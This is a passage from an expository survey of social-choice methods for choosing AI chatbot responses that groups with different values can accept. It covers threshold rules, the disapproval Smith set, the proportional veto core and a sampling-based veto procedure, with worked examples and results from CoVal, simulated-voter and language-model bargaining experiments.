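The strong Pareto rule depends on how groups compare options, and groups with different values disagree about most comparisons. Another way to look for common ground is to ask each group only whether it could accept each option, considered on its own. The options a group accepts form its acceptable set. The method keeps the intersection of these sets, which contains the options that every group accepts.

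In the car-ban example, G1 and G2 both accept a and c, while G3 accepts b and c. The intersection is {c}, so the chatbot can send c. The strong Pareto rule left the choice between a and c open, but the acceptances settle it in favor of c because G3 does not accept a.

However, stricter cut-offs make the intersection more likely to be empty. Raising G3's cut-off from 5 to 6 would be enough in the example, because G3 values c at 5 and would then accept only b. *The preference lattice* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) defines the consensus of a group as the options that all its members consider optimal, which amounts to setting each member's cut-off at that member's highest utility. In the example this consensus is empty, since G1 and G2 like a best and G3 likes b best.

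A looser rule keeps every option that at least a fraction α of the groups accept. Setting α = 1 gives the intersection.

| Share of groups required | Options kept if G3 demands 5 | Options kept if G3 demands 6 |
|---|---|---|
| One third | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| One half | a, c | a, c |
| All | c | none |

A majority threshold survives G3's change of mind, but it lets in a, which has a utility of 0 for G3.

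### Why independence leads to a threshold

Dong and colleagues base their model of collective consent on such acceptances. They consider three reasons for withholding consent: too few voters accept the option, it places a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option is available.

Threshold rules deal with the first reason, and Dong and colleagues prove that a method is a threshold rule if and only if it satisfies independence of other candidates, anonymity and two further axioms:

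- Equality: if two options have the same utility for every voter, either both pass or neither does.
- Approval monotonicity: if an option passes and another voter lowers their cut-off just far enough to accept it, it still passes.

The proof starts with an arbitrary option c. Independence means that whether c passes depends only on which voters accept it, and anonymity means that it depends only on how many do. Monotonicity means that if c passes with k acceptances, it also passes with k + 1. So c needs some minimum number of acceptances, which counts as infinite if c never passes. Equality extends this minimum to every other option d. If c and d have the same utility for every voter, the same voters accept both, and the two must pass or fail together, so d needs as many acceptances as c.

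Lackner and Maly had already proved a similar theorem for ballots that contain only acceptances, in *Approval-Based Shortlisting* (2020). They considered independence a very strong requirement and also studied a weaker one, under which removing a losing option must not affect the winners. Approval voting, which returns the options with the most acceptances, satisfies only the weaker axiom. In the example, it returns only c, which has three acceptances. If G3 stops accepting c, a and c tie at two and both win. So whether a wins depends on whether G3 accepts c.

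Dong and colleagues' axiom, independence of other candidates, is easy to confuse with Arrow's IIA. Under IIA, the comparison between x and y can't depend on a third option z. Under Dong and colleagues' axiom, whether x is kept can't depend on any other option, including y. The axiom would be useless with rankings alone, because a ranking contains no information about an option once all the others are removed. The cut-off supplies that information, which is how threshold rules get around Arrow's theorem.

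These methods do not satisfy IIA in Arrow's sense. Suppose we treat the result as a ranking with two levels, with accepted options above the rest. When α = 1, c ranks above a. If G3 lowered its cut-off to 0, a would also be accepted and would tie with c, although no group had changed its ranking.

The axiom also doesn't protect people's answers from outside influence. It requires the method to ignore b when deciding about c, but a person who has just read b may become more or less willing to accept c, and no way of counting acceptances can correct for that.

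Judging each option in isolation can let a worse option through. Suppose someone writes a new version of c that every group values one point more. All groups prefer the new version but accept both, so any threshold rule keeps both, and whoever chooses from the accepted set may send the worse one. Keeping both violates unanimity if "accepted" and "rejected" are read as the two levels of a ranking. A developer can fix this by applying the strong Pareto rule to the options that pass, but then whether c is kept depends on another option, so the method no longer satisfies independence.

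The four axioms also don't fix the threshold α. Dong and colleagues think that the right value depends on the application: 90% is sensible in some settings, and 40% is enough in others. The choice determines how large a minority must be to block an option. With 1,000 voters and a threshold of 90%, a group of 101 can block any option, while a group of 100 cannot block one that everyone else accepts. The proportional veto core replaces this jump with a veto that grows with the size of the group.

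### When some option has everyone's consent

In the example, a majority threshold keeps option a even though all three groups accept option c. Dong and colleagues regard this as a fault. Their axiom of exclusive unanimity requires a method to return only options that every voter accepts, if any exist.

Thresholds below 1 fail this test once there are enough voters, because every voter can accept one option while just enough accept another for it to pass. (With three groups, any threshold above two thirds amounts to unanimity.) Suppose a method judges each option separately, as independence requires, and accepts an option that some voter rejects. It must still accept that option even if every voter comes to accept a different one, which breaks exclusive unanimity. A method with both properties can therefore accept only options that every voter accepts. The most permissive such method is the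 intersection of the acceptable sets.

Dong and colleagues propose the disapproval Smith set for those willing to give up independence. It compares options in pairs, as majority voting does, but counts a voter in favour of x over y only if the voter rejects y and either accepts x or prefers it to y. A preference between two acceptable options does not count. The method then returns every option that can reach each of the others through a chain of wins or ties. If there are no cycles or ties, this is the single option that beats all the others.

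Under ordinary majority voting, a beats c by two groups to one. Here, G1 and G2's preference for a does not count, because they accept both responses. G3 accepts c and rejects a, so c wins by one to zero. It also beats b by two to zero and d by three to zero, so the disapproval Smith set is {c}.

An option that everyone accepts always beats an option that someone rejects, since no voter counts against it and at least one counts for it. If such options exist, the method therefore returns exactly those. When none exist, it still returns something. For example, if G3 demands 6, it rejects both a and c but likes c better, so c still beats a by one vote to none. Option c also beats b by two votes to one, so the method again returns c, whereas the intersection is empty.

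Because the method returns something so readily, it can return an option that no voter accepts. If all voters rejected every option but ranked them identically, it would return the one they disliked least. It also doesn't guarantee a veto to any group smaller than half the voters. Applying the method only to options that have already passed a majority threshold ensures that the result has majority support, but it still doesn't protect minorities. In the example, the threshold keeps a and c, and the method then keeps only c.

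### How often everyone accepts something

A method that insists on unanimous acceptance is only useful if such options exist. Dong and colleagues counted them in five collections of data.

| Data | Voters | Options | When a voter accepts an option | Cases with an option everyone accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | Annotators, in varying numbers | 4 AI responses | The voter did not flag it as unacceptable | 175 of 319 |
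| Moral Machine | 137 countries | 100 driving policies | It ranks near the top, or agrees with most of the country's strong opinions | 60 of 60 |
| Kidney allocation | 301 people | 100 possible recipients | Its calculated utility is above zero | 0 of 60 |
| Elections | Survey participants | Real candidates | The voter approved it | 0 of 9 |
| Synthetic | 50 simulated voters | 5 | It ranks high enough, or lies close enough to the voter | 0 of 600 |

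CoVal is the closest to the problem of aligning a chatbot. OpenAI collected it by asking people to rank four responses to an ethical prompt and letting them flag any they found unacceptable. In more than half the cases, at least one response had no flags. That is encouraging, but flagging was optional, so people may not have accepted every response they left unflagged, and the true share may be lower. On the other hand, excluding prompts for which nobody flagged anything biases the share downward.

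The Moral Machine result is weaker than it looks because the "voters" are statistical models of whole countries, which leave out disagreement within each country. The original experiment asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident. The policies here are random combinations of 24 moral features, and the researchers calculated which ones each country would accept. The kidney data also offered 100 options per case, but the voters were individual people, and there was no option they all accepted.

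The comparison suggests that a long list of options is no substitute for similar voters. A rough calculation points the same way. Suppose each voter accepts each option with probability p, independently. Then the chance that at least one of m options has the acceptance of all n voters is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵐ.

If each voter accepts each option independently with probability p = 0.9, the chance that at least one of four options is acceptable to every voter is about 82% for ten voters and 2% for fifty. Raising the number of options to 100 increases the chance for fifty voters to 40%. For 300 voters, it stays near zero with any list short enough for people to read. In practice, people tend to accept the same things, which improves the chance. Still, the number of voters appears in the exponent, so a longer list can compensate only so far.

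Longer lists helped somewhat in the synthetic data. When Dong and colleagues varied the number of options from 5 to 50, they found no unanimously accepted option in the shortest lists but some in longer ones. A developer can easily lengthen a list by having a language model draft another hundred responses. Letting a few groups vote, each with one set of acceptable options, would make unanimous acceptance much more likely, but it would hide the disagreement inside each group, as the Moral Machine data do.

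When some options are acceptable to everyone, a majority threshold usually keeps others as well. In 150 of the 175 CoVal cases, it also kept at least one response that somebody had flagged.

### Empty results and the default

An empty result makes sense for some systems. Dong and colleagues mention an energy grid whose operators decide which actions an AI may take without human approval. If no action has society's consent, people approve each one.

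The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded this work through a project called *Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems*. The project is meant to contribute to a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks the behaviour of other AI systems and reduces their risks. ARIA had asked for such research in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals that offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams. Its list of problems included how to serve stakeholders whose goals and tolerance for risk cannot be reconciled. Acceptances suit a gatekeeper well because it must allow or stop an action and has little use for a ranking.

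A chatbot has no such neutral fallback, because refusing to answer is itself a response. In the car-ban example, refusing is d, which no group accepts. The developer could lower α until a response passes, which gives the same result as approval voting. The developer could also ask for new drafts, or ask the groups to demand less, though it is unclear which group should.

Whatever happens after an empty result also affects what the groups accept in the first place. A group that would do well without an agreement has little reason to make concessions. Suppose each group accepts exactly the responses that are at least as good for it as the default. The intersection is then never empty, since it always contains the default, but it may contain nothing else:

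| Default | Responses that every group accepts |
|---|---|
| a | a |
| b | b |
| c | c |
| d | c, d |

When cut-offs are set this way, whoever picks a, b or c as the default also picks the outcome. The groups have something to agree on only if the default is the refusal, which is bad for everyone.

### Language models voting under unanimity

A unanimity rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will propose an option every group accepts, even when such options exist and the default is poor. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a language model play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative publicly requested a plan. Another, the proposer, then made a single offer, and all three voted on it. Under unanimity, one vote against the offer gave every group a fallback payoff.

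The payoffs in one of the games were as follows.

| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| P2 | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| P3 (fallback) | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| P4 | 57 | 47 | 50 |

Both P1 and P4 would have left everyone better off than the fallback. The requesting party asked for P1, but the proposer offered P2, the best plan for its own group. The requesting party voted no, so everyone got the fallback. The proposer's group got 41 points instead of the 57 it would have got under P4.

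This was the usual outcome. Ali ran 60 such games with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, and in all of them the requesting party asked for a plan that benefited everyone. The proposers were reminded that they needed three votes, yet only 6 games ended in a mutual gain. Ali then repeated the games but added a count of how many groups would gain from each plan, which the proposer could have worked out from the payoffs it already had. This time, 31 games ended in a mutual gain.

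Across both versions, the voters passed all 37 offers that benefited everyone, and the requesting party vetoed all 83 that would have harmed it. The problem was the proposers' choice of which plan to offer. Offering one of the four plans at random would have produced a mutual gain half the time, about as often as the proposers did with the counts. Always offering the requested plan would have put a mutual gain to a vote in all 60 games.

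In an earlier experiment with GPT-4.1, unanimity protected groups from ending up worse off than the fallback. Ali compared unanimity with majority rule in 12 games where the groups' interests conflicted, running each game twice under each rule. Majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, and all 15 left some group worse off than the fallback. Unanimity passed only two, and both benefited every group.

These were small games with known payoffs, a short menu and one offer each. The same model played all three roles in each game, and both models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may propose better plans. The results still favour computing the intersection directly over letting agents bargain. A method that collected the three acceptable sets would have found P1 and P4 immediately. Somebody would still have to choose between the two, and the proposer and the requesting party would disagree about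 which to pick.

### Accepting the same rule for different reasons

Keeping only the options that every group accepts does not account for why each group accepts them. Rawls, whose idea of an overlapping consensus Gabriel applied to AI, thought those reasons determine whether an agreement is stable or only a truce.

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, compares shared political principles to theorems that people can derive from different premises. In his main example, a religious believer supports basic liberties because faith itself calls for toleration. A follower of Kant or Mill supports them as part of a wider liberal philosophy. A third person has no such wider doctrine but finds that these political values normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. All three support the same principles on moral grounds.

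Rawls contrasts this with a modus vivendi, such as a treaty between two hostile states that keep to it only while it serves their interests. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century could at best have tolerated each other in this way, because both believed that rulers should suppress heresy. His test is whether the groups would still support the agreement if one of them became dominant.

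In the model of Dong and colleagues, G3's reason for accepting c can affect whether its cut-off changes when it gains influence. If G3 accepts c because it thinks a public chatbot should present both sides, its cut-off should stay the same. If G3 accepts c only because it fears that the chatbot will otherwise argue for the ban, it may demand 6 as soon as that danger passes, and the intersection is then empty. The ballots look the same in both cases, so a developer could learn more by asking groups for their reasons, or by asking again after the balance of power has shifted.

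Gabriel's candidate for an overlapping consensus is human rights, which people support for different reasons. Some consider human life sacred, others see these rights as the product of a contract between state and citizen, and others think they promote welfare. He was more doubtful about principles written specifically for AI. A 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the documents differed considerably in how they interpreted these principles and proposed to implement them. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little representation. Gabriel concluded that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature".

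Vague wording is a particular danger for methods based on acceptance. All three groups might accept the principle that a chatbot should be fair, though G1 thinks fairness requires a clear statement of the evidence for the ban and G3 thinks it requires equal space for both sides. The intersection of accepted principles would then be larger than the intersection of accepted responses, because the wording had hidden a disagreement. Rawls argued similarly that in politics, agreement on principles is worthless unless people also agree on how to reason about applying them. In a later talk, *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) objected that the popular formula of "helpful, honest and harmless" gives too little guidance to a system that deals with several parties. Few people would reject any of the three words, but G1 and G3 could both cite them to support the responses they already prefer.

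## Veto power in proportion to a group's size

Hervé Moulin's proportional veto core lets a group of voters block options in proportion to its size. Roughly, a tenth of the voters can rule out a tenth of the options. This falls between a unanimity rule, under which any group can block an option alone, and a majority threshold, under which no minority can.

### Blocking and vote by veto

Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, set out Moulin's definition. With n voters and m options, a coalition of k voters may veto

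v(k) = ⌈mk/n⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The coalition blocks an option x if its members all prefer the same m − v(k) options to x. They could then veto everything else, including x, and every member would be better off whichever option won. The core consists of the options that no coalition blocks.

In the car-ban example, one group may veto one response, two groups may veto two, and all three may veto three. The groups rank the responses as follows, best first:

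- G1: a, c, b, d
- G2: a, c, d, b
- G3: b, c, d, a

Each group blocks the response it ranks last, because it prefers the other three to it. G1 therefore blocks d, G2 blocks b and G3 blocks a. G1 and G2 cannot jointly block c, because they would need two responses that both groups prefer to c, and a is the only one. The core is therefore {c}.

Dennis Mueller's 1978 voting-by-veto procedure gives the same result. Voters take turns, and each strikes out the remaining option they like least. Mueller assumed one more option than there are voters, as in the example. G1 strikes out d, G2 strikes out b, and G3 strikes out a, which leaves c, whatever the order of the turns.

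The survivor always lies in the core. Suppose there is one more option than voters, and option x survives although a coalition of k voters blocks it. The coalition may veto k options, so its members all prefer the same m − k options to x. That leaves x and k − 1 others. Each member struck out the worst option still available while x was on the list, so each struck out something worse than x. The k members must then have removed k different options from those k − 1, which is impossible. For other numbers of voters and options, Moulin gave each voter several veto tokens and each option several copies, and the same argument works. The core is therefore never empty. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion*, a 2023 paper, cites the converse result that every option in the core survives under some order of vetoes.

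The result of vote by veto can depend on the order of turns, so the procedure violates anonymity even though the core satisfies it. Suppose one voter ranks x, y, z and another ranks y, x, z. If the first voter starts, they strike out z, the second strikes out x, and y wins. If the second starts, x wins. Voters can also gain by being dishonest. When the first voter starts, they could strike out y instead of z, and the second would then strike out z, so x would win.

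Ianovski and Kondratev replaced the turns with a simultaneous process, veto by consumption. Each option starts as one unit of food. All voters eat at the same speed, starting with the option they rank last and moving up their ranking as options run out. The last option to disappear wins. In the car-ban example, the groups finish a, b and d at the same time and then all eat c, so c wins. In the example with two voters, x and y tie.

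Moulin also proved that proportional vetoes are as strong as they can safely be, since any anonymous veto scheme that always leaves at least one option must keep every option in this core. Another way to strengthen the vetoes would be to let a coalition block x when each member prefers enough options to x, even if members prefer different ones. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows that this can block every option. If one voter ranks x, y, z and the other ranks z, y, x, the first blocks z, the second blocks x, and together they block y, because the first prefers x to it and the second prefers z.

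### Which axioms the core satisfies

Anonymity and neutrality follow from the definition, because a coalition's vetoes depend only on its size and the number of options. Unanimity holds because all voters together may veto m − 1 options. If everyone prefers y to x, they can veto everything except y, and so they block x. (If someone else blocks y, both options fail and the core does not separate them.)

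The core can reject a majority's favourite. Ianovski and Kondratev give a case with 100 voters and three options. Sixty voters rank a, b, c and forty rank b, c, a. The forty may veto one option, so they block a. The sixty may also veto only one, which is not enough to block b. Everyone prefers b to c, which rules out c and leaves only b.

Whether this is a good result depends on what is being decided. If a and b were candidates for president, 60% of the public would oppose b's initiatives. If they were meeting times, most people could presumably attend at time b, while time a would leave the hall half-empty. A public chatbot's answer to a contested question looks more like the choice of a meeting time, since it has to be useful to people on both sides.

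A group is protected only above a minimum size, which falls as the number of options grows. If the minority in this example shrank to 33 voters, it could veto nothing. The other 67 could then veto two options, including b, leaving only a. To veto anything alone, a group needs more than a third of the voters when there are three options, and more than 1% when there are a hundred.

The core violates independence because a group's veto power depends on the length of the list. Suppose the developer deletes the refusal d, which no group accepts, from the car-ban example. With three groups and three responses, a single group can no longer veto anything, and two groups can veto only one response. G1 and G2 still block b, but G3 can no longer block a, even though its utility for a is still 0. Deleting d therefore changes the core to {a, c}, and veto by consumption produces a tie between the two.

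The same result can occur with d still on the list. If G3 came to dislike d even more than a, G3 would use its only veto on d, and a would again survive. Every group would still rank a and c as before, so the core also violates Arrow's IIA when "kept" and "rejected" count as the two levels of a ranking.

In *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation*, Kondratev and Ianovski (2024) test rules that choose from the core against a much weaker condition, independence of unanimous losers, which says that an option everybody ranks last should make no difference to the rest. The core itself fails even this condition. If 60 voters prefer a to b and 40 prefer b to a, the 60 block b. If a third option is added that all 100 rank last, the 60 can no longer block b, because they would need two options they prefer to it. Adding options that everybody ranks last therefore makes the core less selective.

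The core is often large. When Ianovski and Kondratev gave 100 simulated voters random rankings of 100 options, the core contained 73% of the options on average. With 101 options, the average fell to 37%, because each voter could then veto one option alone. A developer who needs one response has to choose from within the core, for example by taking the option with the highest Borda count. Recent work extends the idea to other outputs. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) defines a veto core for committees, and *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) studies the complete rankings that result from the order in which voters eliminate options.

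### When the options are endless

A language model can write any number of responses, so "a tenth of the options" has to be defined by something other than a count. One could weight the options unequally, as *Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) does for finite lists. That paper's method also allows unequal weights for voters, which would suit groups of very different sizes.

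In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) measured sets of options by volume instead of counting the options. Each option is a whole policy, which specifies how likely an AI system is to take each action in each situation. They used how often a policy leads to each combination of situation and action as its coordinates, so the possible policies fill a many-sided solid. A coalition with half of the voters can block a policy if its members all prefer a region containing slightly more than half of the solid's volume. To find a policy that no coalition blocks, the groups take turns cutting off the region they like least, each time removing a little less than 1/n of the original volume. Chaudhury and colleagues had earlier used a similar approach to train one model for many users.

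Alamdari and colleagues wanted a method that does not depend on the scale of each group's rewards. Doubling one group's rewards can change which policy has the highest total reward, but it does not change which policies that group prefers, so it does not change the veto core.

However, volume is also arbitrary, because it depends on how the actions are listed. Suppose a system chooses between two actions in a single situation. Half of its possible policies take the first action more than half the time. If someone lists the first action twice under different names, that share rises to three quarters, even though the system can do nothing new.

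Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, instead measure a set of statements by the probability that some chosen source, such as a language model with a fixed prompt, produces a statement from it. If μ(S) is the probability of set S, a coalition T blocks statement x at tolerance ε when all its members prefer every statement in S to x and

μ(S) > 1 − |T|/n + ε.

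The critical epsilon of a statement is the smallest non-negative tolerance at which no coalition blocks it. It equals the largest value of μ(S) + |T|/n − 1 that any coalition can reach, or 0 if that value is negative. The four responses in the example, weighted equally, have the following critical epsilons.

| Response | Coalition with the strongest case | Responses it prefers | Critical epsilon |
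|---|---|---|---|
| a | G3 | b, c, d | 3/4 + 1/3 − 1 ≈ 0.08 |
| b | G1 and G2 | a, c | 1/2 + 2/3 − 1 ≈ 0.17 |
| c | none | – | 0 |
| d | all three | c | 1/4 + 1 − 1 = 0.25 |

Some tolerance ε is necessary when the list of statements is infinite. Suppose that every statement has a successor that everyone prefers and that is half as probable. All voters together then block every statement at ε = 0. For any ε above 0, Chooi and colleagues prove that the statements in the core have a total probability of at least ε.

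### Who chooses the distribution

The source of the statements strongly influences the outcome. In the car-ban example, the probability of a determines whether groups can block a or c. Below one third, G3 can block a. Above one third, G1 and G2 can block c, because the responses they prefer to c have enough weight. Adding one reworded copy of a to the original list raises the weight of that position from 25% to 40%, so c is eliminated even though all three groups accept it. A company whose model tends to argue for the ban would therefore give the ban's supporters extra power.

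Chooi and colleagues consider the dependence on weights an advantage when the weights are fair. They imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and otherwise insults a minority. Even a small minority can block the insults, because they make up only 1% of the model's outputs. A clone-proof voting rule would treat the neutral summaries as one option and let a slim majority choose the insult.

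They suggest several acceptable sources. One is a base model, meaning a model before the training that turns it into an assistant, since base models seem politically more moderate. Another is to pick a voter at random and have a model write from that person's perspective. A third is to weight statements by the total utility voters get from them, after scaling each voter's utilities to add up to 1. In the car-ban example, however, the third option gives a weight of 37% to a. G1 and G2 can then block c, and the core contains only a, the majority's favourite.

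### Finding a statement by sampling

Nobody can ask a whole population to rank infinitely many statements. Chooi and colleagues propose a simple procedure that uses random samples of both:

1. Draw a large number of statements from the source.
2. Pick a voter at random and remove the statement that this voter likes least among those left.
3. Repeat the second step until one statement remains.

The number of statements needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε² and does not depend on the size of the population. If a coalition in the full population blocks a statement at tolerance ε, its share of the voters and the probability of the statements it prefers add up to more than 1 + ε. If the samples estimate both quantities to within ε/4, the sum stays above 1, so the coalition's sampled members still block the statement. The procedure, a form of vote by veto, never selects a statement that the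 sampled voters block. Estimating a share to within ε/4 takes a sample proportional to 1/ε², just as halving the margin of error in an opinion poll takes four times as many respondents. The samples have to be accurate for only one coalition per drawn statement rather than for every possible coalition, and this requirement adds only a logarithmic factor.

No procedure can do much better in the worst case. Suppose there are only two statements and the voters split evenly between them. If one statement has a probability slightly above 1/2 + ε, only that statement is in the core. Identifying it is in effect the same as telling which way a slightly biased coin leans, which takes about 1/ε² tosses. A similar example, in which the statements are equally likely and the voters split slightly unevenly, shows that a procedure also needs to ask voters about 1/ε² questions.

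Producing a good statement is much easier than recognising one. For a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, a sample of 30 statements is enough to contain a member of the core. The procedure's guarantee requires about 10,800 statements and nearly as many questions, and the first voter would have to find the worst of all 10,800. Pairwise comparisons are easier to answer, but the simplest method would need about 58 million of them. These figures are worst-case guarantees, and the experiments suggest that far smaller samples can work.

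### The experiment with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested the method on six political topics. For each run, they took 100 fictional American adults from an existing collection of personas. The language model GPT-5 mini wrote one statement from each persona's perspective and then ranked all 100 statements as that persona would. The researchers applied each voting rule to only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, then calculated the winner's critical epsilon for all 100 voters and 100 statements. The table gives the averages for four of the topics.

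| Method | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare | Trust in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 | 0.0014 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0030 | 0.0033 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0233 | 0.0063 | 0.0050 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0082 | 0.0072 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0158 | 0.0128 |

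The Habermas machine, an AI mediator, chooses between drafts using Schulze, a majority-based rule. Plurality picks the statement that the most voters rank first, and it did worse than random choice on all six topics. This makes sense because a statement can be the favourite of a few voters but rank near the bottom for many others.

The veto rule was expected to do best, since critical epsilon measures exactly what the rule is designed to achieve. The more informative result is that a sample of 20 voters and 20 statements was nearly always good enough. On abortion, the veto rule's winner had a critical epsilon below 0.01 in 95% of runs, compared with 75% for Schulze and 45% for plurality. In data from real elections and other votes, with no sampling, the Borda count again did best among the standard rules and plurality did worst.

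Two features of the set-up probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. The prompt told each persona to write a "bridging statement", so even a random choice was fairly conciliatory. The voters were also simulated, and their rankings depended on how the model was asked for them. When the researchers had the model score the statements, the resulting ranking was in some settings almost exactly the reverse of the order in which the statements appeared. They avoided this by having the model repeatedly pick the ten most preferred and ten least preferred of the remaining statements.

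They also had a GPT model write a new common-ground statement. This worked well for the mixed population but poorly for conservative voters. The averages below are for the topic of abortion.

| Method | Mixed voters | Progressive voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model sees only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0185 | 0.2775 |
| Model also sees 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.0095 | 0.2313 |
| Model sees statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0055 | 0.1980 |
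| Model sees the topic and 20 voters' personas | 0.0030 | 0.0058 | 0.1065 |
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0013 |

A critical epsilon of 0.2775 means that a coalition could lose members equal to more than a quarter of the electorate and still block the statement. For conservative voters, the model that saw only the topic did worse than a random choice among those voters' own statements, which averaged 0.1751. The model probably wrote a compromise for the general public, which was far from a compromise among conservatives. Information about the voters helped, but even with their personas the model did much worse than the veto rule on this topic.

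Giving a model more information did not always help it choose among existing statements. For the mixed population, a model that read all 100 statements on abortion averaged 0.0013, almost as good as the veto rule. When it also received the rankings of 20 voters, its average worsened to 0.0593. Newer models may use rankings better, but a developer who already has the rankings can run the veto rule on them instead.

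### Adding acceptance to the vetoes

Rankings do not show whether a voter finds an option acceptable, so the core can consist of an option that every voter rejects. Dong and colleagues describe this type of case, which can arise with only three voters and four options, w, x, y and z. Each voter ranks a different one of w, x and y last and rejects it, but accepts the other two. All three voters also reject z, which they rank second to last. Each voter vetoes their last choice, which removes w, x and y and leaves only z in the core, even though two of the three voters accept each of the removed options.

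Dong and colleagues' disapproval veto core keeps Moulin's blocking condition and adds a second. A coalition S blocks option x if

- the share of options that all its members prefer to x is greater than 1 − |S|/n, and
- every member rejects x.

They prove that if a method's every exclusion can be attributed to a coalition, and the method satisfies four conditions, then it must exclude at least the options that this core excludes. First, in a fully polarised electorate, a minority must be able to block its worst options in proportion to its size. Second, whether a coalition blocks an option x must not depend on the voters outside it. Third, a coalition that blocks x must still block it if a member comes to prefer more options to x. Fourth, the coalition must also still block x if a member comes to accept more of the other options.

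An option that everyone accepts can now never be blocked, whatever else is on the list. In the car-ban example, no number of reworded copies of a can remove c. But the second condition weakens unanimity, because a voter who accepts an option cannot help to block it, even if everyone prefers something else. Suppose G1 lowers its cut-off to 0 and so accepts all four responses. To block d, the refusal, G2 and G3 would both have to prefer the same set of more than a third of the responses to d. The only response they both prefer is c, which is a quarter of the list. The refusal therefore survives even though all three groups prefer c, whereas Moulin's core would exclude it.

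The second condition also allows options that nobody accepts. In the example with w, x, y and z, the disapproval veto core still returns only z. Dong and colleagues therefore propose a stricter version, the approval-weighted veto core. It replaces the coalition's share of all voters, |S|/n, with |S|/A, where A is the number of voters who accept x. This gives opponents of an unpopular option more power to block it. If more than half of the voters reject x, their |S|/A is above 1 and they can always block it. The method also excludes any option that nobody accepts. Every option it returns is therefore accepted by at least half of the voters, whereas the disapproval veto core guarantees no minimum.

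However, the result can be empty, as it is for w, x, y and z. Moulin showed that this possibility is unavoidable once coalitions can force out more than their proportional share of options. Veto power is the share of options that a coalition of s voters can force out regardless of what the others report. It is s/n for the disapproval veto core and, for coalitions of up to half the voters, s/(n − s) for the approval-weighted version. The second formula comes from the hardest case for the coalition, in which all n − s other voters accept the option.

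| Coalition's share of the voters | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted veto core | Every coalition's power doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 43% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Doubling everyone's power would also guarantee majority acceptance, but it gives small groups twice their share. It also means that a new voter who rejects an option can save it, because a larger electorate makes the existing opponents a smaller share. In 56 of 60 sets of kidney data, Dong and colleagues found cases in which an option would have failed if some of the voters who rejected it had stayed away. The approval-weighted core avoids this problem because an extra rejection does not change the number of voters who accept.

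In the car-ban example, the approval-weighted core returns {c}, even if the developer deletes d. G3 is one opponent against two supporters of a, so its blocking power is 1/2. This exceeds the 1/3 threshold for blocking a when G3 prefers two of the three responses to a. In other cases, deleting an option can change the result, because blocking depends on how many other options the opponents prefer. Like threshold rules, the method can also keep both c and an improved version of c, which violates unanimity.

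Both methods also reward groups for accepting few options, because a group can't block an option it accepts. Dong and colleagues assume honest answers and leave the question of incentives open.

### How the methods did on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested the methods on the five datasets they had used to count unanimously accepted options. They checked how often a majority threshold let in an option that the disapproval veto core would block, and how often that core let in an option without majority acceptance. The last two columns give, for the median case, the acceptance of the least accepted option that each core let in.

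| Data | Cases | Majority threshold fails a minority | Disapproval core lacks majority acceptance | Lowest acceptance, disapproval core | Lowest acceptance, approval-weighted core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 | 71% | 80% |
| Synthetic | 600 | 115 | 347 | 48% | 60% |
| Elections | 9 | 0 | 9 | 4% | 59% |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 | 8% | 51% |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 | 28% | 61% |

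The approval-weighted core had no failures of either kind, as the proofs guarantee. The data show how often the other two methods fail outside constructed examples. In CoVal, where people judged four AI responses, a majority threshold failed a minority on about one prompt in six. With only four responses, such a failure means in effect that more than a quarter of the annotators rejected a response and liked it least. In the synthetic data, the threshold failed most often when voters and options lay along a line, in 68 of 100 cases.

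The disapproval veto core is permissive because opponents of an option have to agree on what would be better. Even if most voters reject an option, no large coalition can block it when they prefer different alternatives. In the synthetic data, the problem grew with the number of options, so it may be worse for language models that generate long lists. The figure of 4% for elections probably overstates the problem. Many of those voters ranked only their favourites, and the researchers treated all the unranked candidates as tied, so the data could not show which of them a minority disliked most.

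Many options can still satisfy both majority acceptance and protection for minorities. In 132 of the 175 CoVal cases with a response that everyone accepted, the approval-weighted core also kept one that somebody had rejected. Applying the disapproval Smith set to the core's results removed all of these extra responses, but whether a response is kept then depends even more on the other responses.

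## Statements and ratings chosen for agreement across groups

Voters have to compare an option with many others to use a veto well. People on a large online platform see only a few of the statements others have written, and usually say only whether they agree. Several platforms therefore score a statement by how much support it gets from people who otherwise disagree. Researchers call this bridging, and call sorting content by such scores bridging-based ranking.

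### Multiplying agreement rates

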